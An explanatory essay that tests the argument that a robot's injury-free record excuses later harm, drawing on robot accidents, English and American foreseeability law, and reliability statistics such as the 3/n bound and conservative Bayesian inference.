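# Does a robot's good safety record show that it will not use excessive force in a new situation? The technical evidence and the law of foreseeability

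## The argument from a clean record

Robots work close to people in shopping centres, hospitals and streets, and most go for long periods without hurting anyone. A clean record is a period of operation in which nobody observes an injury, though it may include near misses, events that could have hurt someone but did not. When a robot with a clean record injures a person, its maker or operator tends to cite the record, both to reassure the public that the robot is safe and to suggest that nobody could have foreseen the accident. Whether the record supports either claim depends partly on statistics and engineering and partly on law.

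The injuries in question come from excessive force, which engineers and lawyers define differently. Engineers consider force excessive when the contact force or pressure is more than the touched part of the body can bear without pain or injury. Lawyers consider it excessive when it is more than the law allows against a person in the circumstances. If a robot breaks someone's finger, it has exceeded the engineering limit, but no one has necessarily acted unlawfully.

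### The argument and its premises

In July 2016 a K5 security robot, five feet tall and weighing 300 pounds, collided with a 16-month-old boy at a shopping centre in Palo Alto, California. The maker's press release (Knightscope, 2016) admitted a scrape and a bruise but called the collision a "freakish accident". Under the heading "Track Record", it said the robots had travelled over 25,000 miles, operated for 35,000 hours and had thousands of encounters with adults, children and pets, all without a reported incident. Ten years later a delivery robot from Coco Robotics ran into a glass bus shelter in Chicago, hurting nobody. A company vice-president responded that Coco's robots had completed more than a million miles of deliveries and that this was the first incident of its kind, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026).

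Chess officials in Moscow made the same argument in 2022, after a chess-playing robot arm broke the finger of a seven-year-old who had made his move before the robot finished its own. *Chess robot grabs and breaks finger of seven-year-old opponent* (The Irish Times, 2022) reported that one official pointed to the many exhibitions the robot had played without incident, and another called it "absolutely safe".

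Nobody in these episodes set the reasoning out in full. Written as steps, it runs:

1. The robot has had many encounters with people and has injured no one.
2. Those encounters are a fair sample of the situation in which it later did harm.
3. It is still the same robot.
4. Had it been dangerous, the record would have shown it.
5. So a reasonable person would not have expected the harm.
6. So no one is liable.

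An encounter is one occasion when the robot is close enough to touch a person. Encounters are a better unit than the miles and hours that companies often quote, because a robot can travel many miles in an empty corridor.

### A hospital robot

To test the premises, suppose a hospital has a transport robot with an arm run by a learned controller, a kind of software explained below. The robot has 20,000 encounters in an outpatient building and injures no one. The hospital then moves it to a rehabilitation ward, where a patient loses balance and grabs the arm, and the robot injures the patient's hand. The maker and the hospital both cite the 20,000 injury-free encounters.

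Their reasoning resembles an established argument in safety engineering, the "proven-in-use" argument, which justifies using an existing component in a new system on the basis of its service history. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, worked out the conditions such a history must meet to support a numerical safety claim. The environment must be representative, the components must be similar, every failure must be observable, and all failures and hours of use must be recorded. These conditions closely match the first four premises, and each can fail in an ordinary way.

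By stipulation, the hospital robot has injured no one, but a real record is only as good as the reporting behind it. *K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* (Crowe, 2016) reports that the parents of the boy in Palo Alto said a security guard had told them the robot hurt another child days earlier. Nobody appears to have confirmed this. Knightscope's own account provides stronger evidence that a record can miss an injury. According to the company, the robot's sensors registered no vibration alert during the collision, and its motors did not fault as they would on hitting an obstacle. If Knightscope had counted accidents from those two signals alone, it would have missed a collision that bruised a child.

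Premise 2, that the encounters are a fair sample, is the weakest part of the argument for the hospital robot. Outpatients mostly walk past it, but patients in a rehabilitation ward may be relearning to walk, and people who are falling grab what is nearest. Each element of the accident (a corridor, a patient, a hand, the arm) may have appeared somewhere in the 20,000 encounters, but the combination may have appeared too rarely to tell us much, or never, and that is enough to make the situation new. The operating conditions, meaning the kinds of situation a robot meets and how often it meets each, can also change without anyone moving the robot to a new site. Vijay Kumar, the dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, suspected that changing light and reflections caused the Chicago bus-shelter crashes. Winter dirt and snow make the glass easier for a robot to detect, and rain can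 wash it clear. If he is right, a winter of safe deliveries past a shelter is poor evidence that a robot will pass the same shelter safely in spring.

The old record still has some value. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, criticises the common practice of either reusing all the earlier evidence in the new setting or discarding it all. Some of what was learned in the outpatient building, such as whether the robot stops for a person standing in its path, probably carries over to the ward.

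Premise 3, that it is still the same robot, can fail when a company updates the software. Schäbe and Braband hold that fixing a bug usually makes a component a different one for the purposes of the count, which is awkward for companies that conscientiously fix problems. After one of its robots went through a bus shelter in Chicago, Serve Robotics changed the software so that its robots slow down near shelters. The change was sensible, but strictly speaking the earlier miles belong to a slightly different machine.

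That leaves premise 4, that a danger would have shown itself. We can calculate statistically how many encounters it takes to reveal a danger of a given size, but no number is enough if the trigger never occurs. Schäbe and Braband give the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. One of its software faults was present from the start but took effect only when an operator entered an unusual sequence of keystrokes within eight seconds. Operators needed practice to type that fast, so the danger grew as they became more skilled. Treatments by slower operators could not reveal the fault, however many there were.

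### Programmed and learned controllers

A robot's controller is the software that turns what the robot senses into movements. In a programmed controller, an engineer writes the rules, such as which path to follow and the force sensor reading above which the robot must stop. Another engineer can read these rules and work out what the robot's arm will do when someone pulls on it, even in cases nobody has tried.

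A learned controller, or policy, is trained from data or by trial and error. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes training from data, in which an expert supplies examples of the task done well, each a series of observations paired with the robot's actions, and training produces a policy that outputs actions for new observations. *SPACE* (2026) gives the usual mathematical form. Training adjusts a neural network to maximize the average of log π(a | o) over the recorded pairs, where π(a | o) is the probability that the policy assigns to action a when the robot observes o. The network thus learns to give high probability to what the demonstrator did. Because the average covers only recorded pairs, if no demonstration includes a patient hanging from the arm, no term in the formula directly sets what the arm should do then, but the network will still output some movement.

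Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, contrasts older industrial robots with those now entering hospitals and homes. For decades engineers wrote a fixed program and put the machine in a cage, and safety standards assumed that anyone who could map an arm's path could bound its risk. The newer robots run on large general-purpose AI models, and Barez writes that no factory test can predict what such a model will do with an unfamiliar object. In practice the two kinds of robot overlap. *SPACE* notes that a policy's output usually goes as a command to a second, underlying controller, so a single arm can combine learned and conventional software. A robot with a fixed program can also injure someone, because it will repeat its motions even when a finger is in the way.

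The maker of a programmed controller can support its clean record by pointing to the rules it follows. A learned controller has no written rules to read for the case of the falling patient, so its maker has to rely more on the record and the test results.

### Negligence, strict liability and foreseeability

The last two premises are legal. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. In Lord Atkin's classic English statement, reproduced by the legal digest swarblaw, people must take reasonable care to avoid acts or omissions that they "can reasonably foresee would be likely to injure your neighbour". A neighbour is anyone so closely affected by a person's conduct that the person ought to have them in mind. Harm is foreseeable in this sense if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have recognised the risk of that kind of harm beforehand. Abungu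 (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, gives the traditional reason for this requirement, that it would be unfair to hold people to account for freak accidents, so Knightscope's choice of adjective would help a legal defence.

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof that the defendant was careless. An injured person can often sue for both strict liability and negligence. *Robot delivery gone wrong* (FOX 10 Phoenix, 2026) reports that a parking attendant at Arizona State University is suing Starship Technologies for strict product liability and negligence. She says a delivery robot made by the company backed into her and knocked her down. A clean record is most relevant to the negligence claim because it bears on what a careful company would have expected.

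Even under strict liability, American courts ask whether the defendant could foresee at least the category of harm, according to a law professor's column in Communications of the ACM. A company that demolishes a building with explosives must pay if the vibrations bring down a nearby parking garage, even if it followed best practice. But in 1954 a court in Washington State refused to make a blasting company pay when the vibrations led mink on a nearby farm to kill their young.

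### From safety to excuse

Premises 1 to 4 support the prediction that the robot will continue to be safe. Premises 5 and 6 turn that prediction into an excuse. Either the prediction or the excuse can hold without the other.

A defendant can have a good excuse for a practice that turns out to be dangerous. In October 1947, spinal anaesthetics given for minor operations at a hospital in Chesterfield, England, paralysed two men from the waist down. The hospital had been keeping the glass ampoules of anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, to protect patients from infection, and phenol had seeped in through invisible cracks. The anaesthetist had checked each ampoule for cracks, but competent anaesthetists in Britain did not know in 1947 that phenol could get through cracks they couldn't see. A textbook first drew the profession's attention to the danger in 1951. In *Roe v Minister of Health*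 (1954), the England and Wales Court of Appeal found no negligence. "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles", Lord Justice Denning said. The storage method was fairly new, so the defendants had no long clean record to offer, and they won because the profession had not yet known of the danger.

A maker or operator can also be liable when the prediction of safety was sound. Suppose the demolition company had brought down a hundred buildings without damaging anything next door. The prediction that the next job would go well would be sound, but the company would still have to pay for the garage. Similarly, suppose the hospital robot's failure probability in the ward, the chance that its behaviour causes an injury in a single encounter, was tiny. A court could still find the arm defective under strict liability, or ask under negligence whether the maker knew that patients grab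 at things and left out a cheap safeguard.

Premise 6 is also weak because it says "no one", when the maker and the hospital may each have an excuse that the other lacks. The maker may not have known about the move to the ward, and the hospital may not have known what the training data left out.

### Unexpected, unpredictable, unforeseeable

The argument is persuasive largely because people use "unexpected", "unpredictable" and "unforeseeable" as if they meant the same thing. Harm is unexpected if the people involved did not actually have it in mind. A movement is unpredictable if nobody could have worked out beforehand that the robot would make it. Harm is legally unforeseeable only if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would not have recognised the risk of that kind of harm.

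A reasonable person could foresee that a seven-year-old in a fast game might move too early, even though the Moscow accident was evidently unexpected. One official said it was the first he could recall, and added that "apparently, children need to be warned". What an operator should foresee also depends on other companies' accidents. In Chicago, Coco's robot hit a bus shelter two days after a Serve robot had gone through another one. It may well have been Coco's first such crash, but a careful operator would have followed the news of Serve's.

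A claim of unpredictability is harder to answer, because learned controllers often are unpredictable. Smart, Grimm and Hartzog, in *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems*, ask how builders can be at fault when they could not reasonably have anticipated "the behavior (and thus risk)" of their tools. The inference from unforeseeable behavior to unforeseeable risk is doubtful. Kumar said of delivery robots that developers find it really hard to predict what will go wrong, and also that "there are millions of things that can go wrong and will go wrong". Both can be true. No one could have calculated exactly how the hospital robot's arm would move when the patient seized it, but any engineer asked to list the hazards of a powered arm among unsteady patients would put hand injuries near the top. Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, argues that the creators of AI systems,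 unlike the public, know to expect the unexpected from them. If that is right, a maker who pleads that its controller is unpredictable has admitted to knowing about a risk.

Much then depends on how the parties describe the accident. Abungu expects injured people to frame the risk in general terms and defendants to dwell on the particular chain of events. "A robot arm hurt a patient who grabbed it" sounds foreseeable. "The controller, receiving a sideways pull that it had never met in training, tightened its grip" sounds much less so, though both could describe the same accident. If courts always accepted the general description, foreseeability would exclude nothing, since any machine might hurt somebody somehow. The column in Communications of the ACM describes a hypothetical case near the limit of foreseeability. A self-driving car with a "sterling safety record", built to experiment with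 saving fuel, works out that it runs more efficiently if it starts the day with a full battery. It runs its petrol engine overnight in the garage, and the fumes kill the household. The designers had considered crashes but not carbon monoxide. It is much easier to foresee that a robot arm might hurt someone's hand.

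## What a record without injuries proves when nothing changes

Suppose the hospital never moves its robot to the rehabilitation ward. The robot stays in the outpatient building, running the same software and meeting the same mix of people, so premises 2 and 3 are true by stipulation. The hospital still has to infer from 20,000 encounters without an injury that the robot is unlikely to injure anyone. These are the best conditions for inferring safety from a clean record, and we can calculate how much the record proves under them.

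### The 3/n limit

Let p be the robot's failure probability. The robot gets through one encounter harmlessly with probability 1 − p, and through n encounters with probability (1 − p)^n. A dangerous robot could have a long clean run by luck, so statisticians ask how large p could be before the run would require implausible luck, usually one chance in twenty. That means solving

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p is about 3/n.

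For 20,000 encounters, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is no higher than 3/20,000, or 1.5 in 10,000. But a robot at that limit would injure three people on average in its next 20,000 encounters, with a 95% chance of at least one injury. A robot that injures one person per 20,000 encounters on average has a 37% chance of producing this clean record. Premise 4, that a danger would already have caused an injury, is therefore true of large dangers but doubtful for any danger with a probability much smaller than 3/n.

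"95% confidence" is also easy to misread. It means that if the failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains. It measures how stringently the record tested the robot, and is not a 95% probability that the robot is below the limit. Calculating that probability requires first stating how likely the various values of p were before the record began.

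### The chance of a second clean period

Statisticians call such a starting judgement a prior, and Bayesian inference is the method of updating it with evidence. The simplest prior is the uniform one, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Averaged over all those values, the chance of n clean encounters is 1/(n+1), and the chance of 2n clean encounters is 1/(2n+1). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that a robot with n clean encounters will have n more:

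(n+1)/(2n+1)

For the hospital robot this is 20,001/40,001, or about one half. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, obtained the same result for software running continuously. After any period without failure, an observer with no other knowledge should give even odds that the software will run for the same length of time again without failing.

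By the same method, the chance that the robot's next encounter will go well is much higher, at (n+1)/(n+2), or 20,001/20,002. A clean record is good evidence about the next afternoon, but the evidence gets weaker as the forecast period approaches the length of the record.

A prior more favourable than the uniform one has to rest on something other than the record. An engineer might call the uniform prior absurd, because it gives only one chance in a thousand that the robot injures fewer than one person per thousand encounters, and no hospital would let a machine like that near patients. Littlewood and Strigini admit that their own version is "rather unrealistic". They consider a system that must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but has been tested for only a thousand. In one of their examples, an observer who accepts the system after the test must have believed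 beforehand that it had a 46% chance of lasting the million hours, so the test contributed very little.

### Very low failure rates

Some industries require far more safety than any feasible record could demonstrate. Aviation rules call for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. According to Littlewood and Strigini, engineers without prior knowledge would need to watch a system run for a billion hours, about 114,000 years, without failure before they could give even odds that it would run another billion without failure. Running many copies at once shortens the wait, but it can still be impractically long. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system with one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour mission. The first failure would take about 114,000 years on average to appear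 with ten copies on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report on self-driving cars by Kalra and Paddock. American road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Kalra and Paddock used the formula above to calculate that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

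The rarer the harm, the longer the injury-free record needed to show that a robot is safe. Police and hospitals record about 77 injuries for every 100 million miles of human driving, so a few million injury-free miles could show that a self-driving car injures people no more often than human drivers do. To show that its robot injures fewer than one person per million encounters, the hospital would need three million encounters without an injury, 150 times what it has.

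A computer can simulate millions of encounters overnight. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier paper after two decades and agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. They added that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the simulated conditions and the software that marks each run as a pass or a failure can be trusted.

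Prior knowledge can shorten the test. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) consider engineers who are already 90% confident that their cars are a hundred times safer than the target. These engineers would need 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the RAND figure, to be 95% confident of meeting the target. But those miles raise their confidence only from 90% to 95%, and the initial 90% has to come from another source.

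### Conservative Bayesian inference

To use a full prior, an assessor must say how probable every possible value of p is. Zhao and colleagues warn that people tend to choose a mathematically convenient curve, and that with few or no failures the answer depends heavily on that choice. Conservative Bayesian inference requires less information. In the version Bishop and colleagues use, the assessor supplies only one number, capital P, the probability that the design has no dangerous fault. The calculation then finds the most pessimistic forecast consistent with P and the clean record.

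It works as follows. If the robot does have a fault, let x be the chance that it would have got through the past record anyway. The forecast covers a future period k times as long as the past one, so the chance of getting through both periods is x^(1+k). A robot without a fault gets through everything. The probability of a clean past is therefore P + (1 − P)x, and the probability of a clean past followed by a clean future is P + (1 − P)x^(1+k). Given that the past was clean, the chance of a clean future is the ratio

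[P + (1 − P)x^(1+k)] / [P + (1 − P)x]

Nobody knows x, so the method takes the value between 0 and 1 that makes the ratio smallest. Spreading belief over several possible faults cannot give a worse answer than the worst single fault.

The forecast is excellent when x is 0 or 1. If x is 0, the fault is so severe that it would certainly have injured someone already, so the clean record rules it out. If x is 1, the fault is so rare that it will not matter in the future either. The worst fault is between these extremes, rare enough to have caused no injuries so far but common enough to cause one later.

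For the hospital, P = 0.9 and k = 5 mean 90% confidence that the arm has no dangerous fault and a forecast covering the next 100,000 encounters. The ratio is smallest when x is about 0.69. The numerator is then 0.911 and the denominator 0.969, so the chance of no injury is 0.94. In this worst case, the fault would injure about one person in every 54,000 encounters. A robot with that fault has a 69% chance of injuring no one in the first 20,000 encounters and an 11% chance of injuring no one in all 120,000.

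The hospital could have put the chance at 0.9 before the robot's first encounter with a patient, because a robot without a fault will complete a period of any length without an injury. The 20,000 encounters raised that figure by four percentage points. For a shorter forecast of another 20,000 encounters, the same prior gives at least 97%, compared with 50% under the uniform prior. Both calculations use the same record, so the difference comes entirely from what the hospital believed at the start.

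Bishop and colleagues tabulated how large P must be to support forecasts of different lengths. Here are some of their values, with the hospital's encounters added:

| Length of forecast | P needed for 90% confidence of no injury | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 times the record (4,000 encounters) | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Equal to the record (20,000) | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 times (100,000) | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
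| 10 times (200,000) | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 100 times (2 million) | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

A record without injuries provides much of the support for a short forecast. An assessor who starts out thinking that a dangerous fault is as likely as not can still be 95% confident that the next 4,000 encounters will be free of injuries. For a forecast covering a hundred times as many encounters as the record, reaching 95% confidence requires being about 95% confident beforehand that the robot has no dangerous fault, so long forecasts depend almost entirely on what the maker knew before the robot began work.

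It therefore matters where P comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest taking earlier systems that passed the same kind of checks and estimating P from the fraction that proved free of safety faults after long use. If a maker's last eight robots all had no dangerous faults, and we knew nothing else, the (n+1)/(n+2) rule would give the ninth a probability of 9/10. This is just enough for the example above, but establishing that even one robot has no dangerous fault takes a very long record of its own.

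A high P is hard to defend for a learned controller. Bishop and colleagues consider a real chance of perfection plausible for very simple systems, but generally not for vehicle controls that depend on machine learning. If P is zero, the worst-case forecast is zero, however long the record. The assessor can instead claim that p is probably below some tiny limit. This is nearly as good as claiming that p is zero over a short period, but over a long one the limit restricts what the record can prove. If the assessor starts with a limit of one in a thousand, the method will never support a lower figure, even after a billion clean encounters. Bishop and colleagues call such a forecast "neither useful nor credible" and say that engineers would have to use other evidence, such as further simulation and verification, to lower the limit as the record grows.

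### When a clean record should raise confidence

A clean record is still strong evidence against gross dangers, which do get through careful engineering. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight. The first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket, as a single flight showed.

*How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) shows why the early part of a record matters so much. Suppose a regulator is 99% sure that a system fails once in a billion missions, but believes the rate could be as high as one in a thousand if that claim is wrong. The worst-case risk of failure on the next mission is then about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed rate. Nearly all of that risk comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong. A run of safe missions lowers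 it by making the worst possible failure rates less and less believable, whereas making the claim more ambitious would not help.

The worst-case chance of failure can fall quickly. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues imagined an expert who is 99% sure that a program fails less than once in 2,000 uses. Allowing for the possibility that the expert is badly wrong, the worst-case chance of failure on the next use starts at about one in 95 and falls to about one in 1,750 after 50 uses without a failure.

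Ordinary testing can also support moderate claims. The same paper gives a standard result that if a system handles 4,602 demands without failure, engineers can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand demands. The safety case for the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England relied on a claim of about that size. The plant's designers had wanted the software that shuts down the reactor in an emergency to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but in the early 1990s experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that once in a thousand would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. The regulators accepted that figure on other evidence, and extensive testing under realistic conditions later supported it.

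A clean record is most useful as evidence of safety for simple machines in closed environments. Bishop and colleagues contrast self-driving cars for the public with machines such as a self-moving crane in a factory or a heavy truck in an open mine. The crane's task is limited and well understood, so its makers can check the design thoroughly and defend a high P. Its surroundings change little, and its owners have little reason to keep changing the software. For one imaginary fleet of this kind, with P at 0.92, the researchers found that early in the fleet's life they could be 95% confident it would have no accident for the rest of its life.

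Makers of complicated robots sometimes try to gain this advantage by adding a simple safety monitor, such as one that brakes when a laser sensor detects an obstacle approaching too fast. Engineers can check the monitor far more thoroughly than the learned controller it supervises. In traffic, however, dangerous situations may be too complex for a simple monitor to recognise or resolve. Engineers also cannot measure how well a monitor works separately from the machine it protects, because its success depends on which mistakes that machine makes. The hospital's outpatient corridors are simpler than a city street, but a robot arm moving among patients is much less predictable than a crane on a factory floor.

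### Staged deployment

If a record supports only forecasts of limited length, a cautious operator can start with limited operation and use each period without injuries to justify the next. Bishop and colleagues call the amount of future operation that a record supports, at a chosen level of confidence, the confidence horizon. This horizon is a multiple of past operation, so it grows with each month of operation without injuries.

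In one example, a maker of self-driving cars is 80% confident before testing that its cars are about as safe as human drivers, and it requires a 90% chance of no accident. That allows three times as much future driving as past driving. One car drives for a month without an accident, which justifies three cars for the second month, and then nine for the third. The cars have then accumulated 13 vehicle-months, enough to justify 39 more, so the nine cars can continue for a little over four months. The shortcut used here is accurate only for roughly the first 100 vehicle-months, after which the small risk that the maker allowed for at the outset begins to add up.

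The horizon is shorter when a fleet is growing. If the record supports five times as much operation again and the fleet stays the same size, one clean year justifies five more. If the fleet instead grows at a steady rate from nothing, total operation increases with the square of time. It reaches six times the first year's total after √6 years, or about 2.45, so the horizon after one year is roughly a year and a half. In the imaginary fleet of simple machines, five vehicles run for two years before mass production starts. Adding ten vehicles a month then cuts the horizon to 10 months. If the operator adds three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below about 15 months.

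Staging is sound because nobody has to trust a long forecast based on a short record. The first patients and pedestrians still bear a risk that later ones will not, and the operator has to be willing to stop. The maker in the example accepts up to a 10% chance of an accident within each horizon, and a hospital could reasonably ask for a lower one.

### Independent encounters and a constant failure probability

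All these calculations are valid only if the probability of failure stays constant and the outcome of one encounter does not affect the chances in the next.

The failure probability p can be constant even if some encounters are more dangerous than others, because it is an average over the whole mix. A child running past the hospital robot, for example, may be at much greater risk than an adult sitting down. But premises 2 and 3 require both the mix and the robot to stay the same. Bishop and colleagues point out that a single test vehicle cannot sample all the regions where a future fleet will drive. Commenting on the RAND calculation in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the safety engineer Koopman (2025) suggested that software updates may arrive as often as every week. If either the mix or the robot changes, applying the earlier record takes a separate argument. Butler and Finelli add that engineers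 need even more testing if the failure probability varies with time, because they have to estimate it at each point.

Independence fails when encounters come in clusters. If the same 50 outpatients attend every week and have learned to keep clear of the arm, 20,000 encounters with them contain much less information than 20,000 encounters with strangers. Bishop and colleagues consider independence an acceptable approximation when accidents are rare, but *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites later work in which small departures from independence significantly affected conservative forecasts. The hospital would do well to count the different people involved as well as the encounters.

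### What one injury does to the estimate

Suppose now that the robot injures someone in its 20,000th encounter, still in the outpatient building. How much the estimate changes depends on the method. The 95% limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or 2.4 in 10,000. Under the uniform prior, the chance of getting through the next 20,000 encounters without an injury falls from one half to one quarter. In a similar comparison by Salako and Muhammad, also under a uniform prior, a system that needs 4,602 test demands without a failure to support a given claim needs 9,229 in total if one of them fails.

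In the simplest form of conservative Bayesian inference, the forecast drops to zero after the injury. The assessor had stated only one belief, that the robot might have no dangerous fault, and the injury refuted it. The assessor set no limit on how bad a fault might be, so the worst case is a robot that injures people in almost every encounter. Salako and Muhammad defend this result, which looks extreme after 19,999 safe encounters, by arguing that the method can use only what the assessor was prepared to assert. An assessor who had also given probabilities for several ranges of p would still have a usable forecast.

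After an injury, the maker will usually repair the fault and may want to start a new count. Salako and Muhammad point to earlier work showing that it is more cautious to keep the old count, including the injury, and assume that the repair changed nothing. Repairs to complex software sometimes introduce new faults, and a new count would leave out the only injury on record.

Even a robot that is as safe as its maker claims will hurt someone if it works for long enough. If the hospital robot's true failure probability were one in 200,000 per encounter, it would have about a 10% chance of injuring somebody in its first 20,000 encounters. For a robot ten times as dangerous, the chance would be 63%. After a single injury, the hospital would have good reason to suspect that it owned the more dangerous robot, but it could not be sure.

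## When the situation or the robot has changed

The hospital's 20,000 encounters put an upper limit of 1.5 in 10,000 on the robot's probability of failure, but only in the outpatient building and with the software it ran there. Moving the robot to the rehabilitation ward casts doubt on premise 2, that the encounters are a fair sample, and updating its software casts doubt on premise 3, that it is still the same robot. The same formula applies to both changes.

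### What makes a situation new

Sort the robot's encounters into kinds: someone walks past, someone stands in the way, someone grabs the arm. Let t be the share of encounters that belong to a given kind, and q the chance that the robot injures someone in an encounter of that kind. The overall failure probability is the sum over all the kinds:

p = t₁q₁ + t₂q₂ + … + tₖqₖ

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, use this sum to compare one system in two environments. Moving the robot changes the t's. The q's stay the same only if each kind of encounter is much the same in both places. Pulls on the arm may not be, because a falling patient who hangs on it pulls much harder than an outpatient whose sleeve catches on it. A software update changes some or all of the q's.

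A clean record is evidence about the whole sum, but it is weak evidence about any single q unless that kind of encounter came up often. A situation is therefore new if it is absent from the record or appears too rarely to be informative. If no one in a wheelchair ever visited the outpatient building, the robot could be certain to injure wheelchair users and still have a perfect record. A kind of encounter that was rare can also become common, as grabs do on the ward. Familiar conditions can also occur in a new combination. For example, the robot may have passed many people on crutches and crossed many wet floors, but never passed someone on crutches on a wet floor. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it now encounters.

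The number of possible situations grows quickly as factors are added. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) describes driving conditions by weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed. With only two values for each factor, there are 32 kinds of situation. Twenty such factors would give more than a million, and 20,000 encounters could cover at most 2% of them. Many of the rest would never occur in a hospital, but nobody can tell from the record which ones matter.

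### From the outpatient building to the ward

Suppose people grab the robot or fall against it in 1 of 50,000 encounters in the outpatient building and in 1 of 100 on the ward. Suppose also that half of these events injure someone and that the robot causes no other injuries.

| | Outpatient building | Rehabilitation ward |
|---|---|---|
| Grabs and falls | 1 in 50,000 encounters | 1 in 100 |
| Share that injure | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
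| Failure probability | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Chance of 200 encounters without injury | 99.8% | 37% |
| Chance of 20,000 encounters without injury | 82% | practically zero |

A robot like this one would complete 20,000 encounters in the outpatient building with a clean record 82% of the time, and there is a 67% chance that nobody grabbed it in any of them. When the situation changes, the same robot's failure probability rises 500-fold.

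The 95% limit for the old building was correct, and the true rate there was well below it. Applying it to the ward would be a mistake, because the true rate there is 33 times higher than the limit.

Even if the hospital had compared the two buildings' visitors in general terms, it might have missed the danger. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues measure how far two mixes of situations differ by adding up the differences in the share of each kind and halving the total, which gives 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with nothing in common. If only grabs and falls changed, the distance between the outpatient building and the ward would be about 0.01, which looks like an excellent match. The measure does not include q, so a small distance does not make a record safe to reuse, although a large one is still a useful warning.

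The hospital can do better by treating the kinds of encounter separately and relying on its record only for people who walk past the robot. Suppose it also knows that 1 ward encounter in 100 will involve a grab or a fall, perhaps because staff have counted how often patients clutch at trolleys. The hospital cannot use the record to rule out that every such encounter causes an injury, because even then the robot would have had a 67% chance of causing no injuries in the old building. It can therefore conclude only that the failure probability on the ward is no higher than about 1 in 100.

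Better evidence about grabs would lower that figure. By the 3/n rule, 300 grabs without an injury would show with 95% confidence that no more than 1 grab in 100 causes an injury. Observing 300 grabs in the outpatient building would take about 15 million encounters. Engineers could stage 300 grabs in a few days with an instrumented dummy, if the dummy pulls as patients do. With this robot, they would probably see a dangerous result within the first few attempts.

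### How much of an old record carries over

If the new situation is no harder than the old one, the reasoning is much simpler. Salako and colleagues give the example of a stressful test, in which engineers expose a system to the dangerous kinds of demand more often than real use will, while keeping each kind realistic. Whatever the q's are, the sum in real use can then be no larger than in the test, so success in the test supports a claim about real use. If the hospital robot had spent its 20,000 clean encounters on the ward, the hospital could have moved it to the outpatient building with some confidence, but the robot moved from the outpatient building to the ward.

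In practice nobody can be certain that a new setting is no harder. Three of the researchers who measured the distance between mixes have since calculated how much it helps to believe this without being certain. Their example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* is a self-driving car that has driven through a winter without failure and will now drive in summer, in the same city and with the same software. They measure driving in scenarios, or short episodes, and want to show that the car fails in no more than 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios.

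Before seeing the record, the assessor in the example is 80% confident that the car fails in no more than 1 scenario in 10,000 in winter, and equally confident that it meets the same limit in summer. The assessor is also 90% confident that the car does no worse in summer than in winter, because difficult scenarios, such as those with rain or poor visibility, fall from 14% of the total in winter to 9% in summer. Conservative Bayesian inference then gives a worst-case confidence that the car meets the limit in summer.

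After 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter evidence, that confidence is 0.844. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to about 0.899. The researchers calculate that the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. The gain levels off as the winter record grows, because the maximum confidence depends on the assessor's judgements.

These results come from a worked example, not from measurements of real cars, and the 90% is a judgement. Bad weather is less common in summer, so it is plausible that summer is no worse. But summer may also bring more children and cyclists onto the streets, and whether that matters depends on how the car behaves around them.

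The exchange rate does not apply to the hospital's move. Patients grab the robot 500 times as often on the ward, so nobody could honestly claim 90% confidence that the ward is no worse. In the model, the old record supports a claim about the new setting only through that belief. Without it, the assessor can rely only on the encounters that take place on the ward and on what was believed about the ward beforehand. The old record is still useful only as evidence about particular kinds of encounter that both buildings share, as described above.

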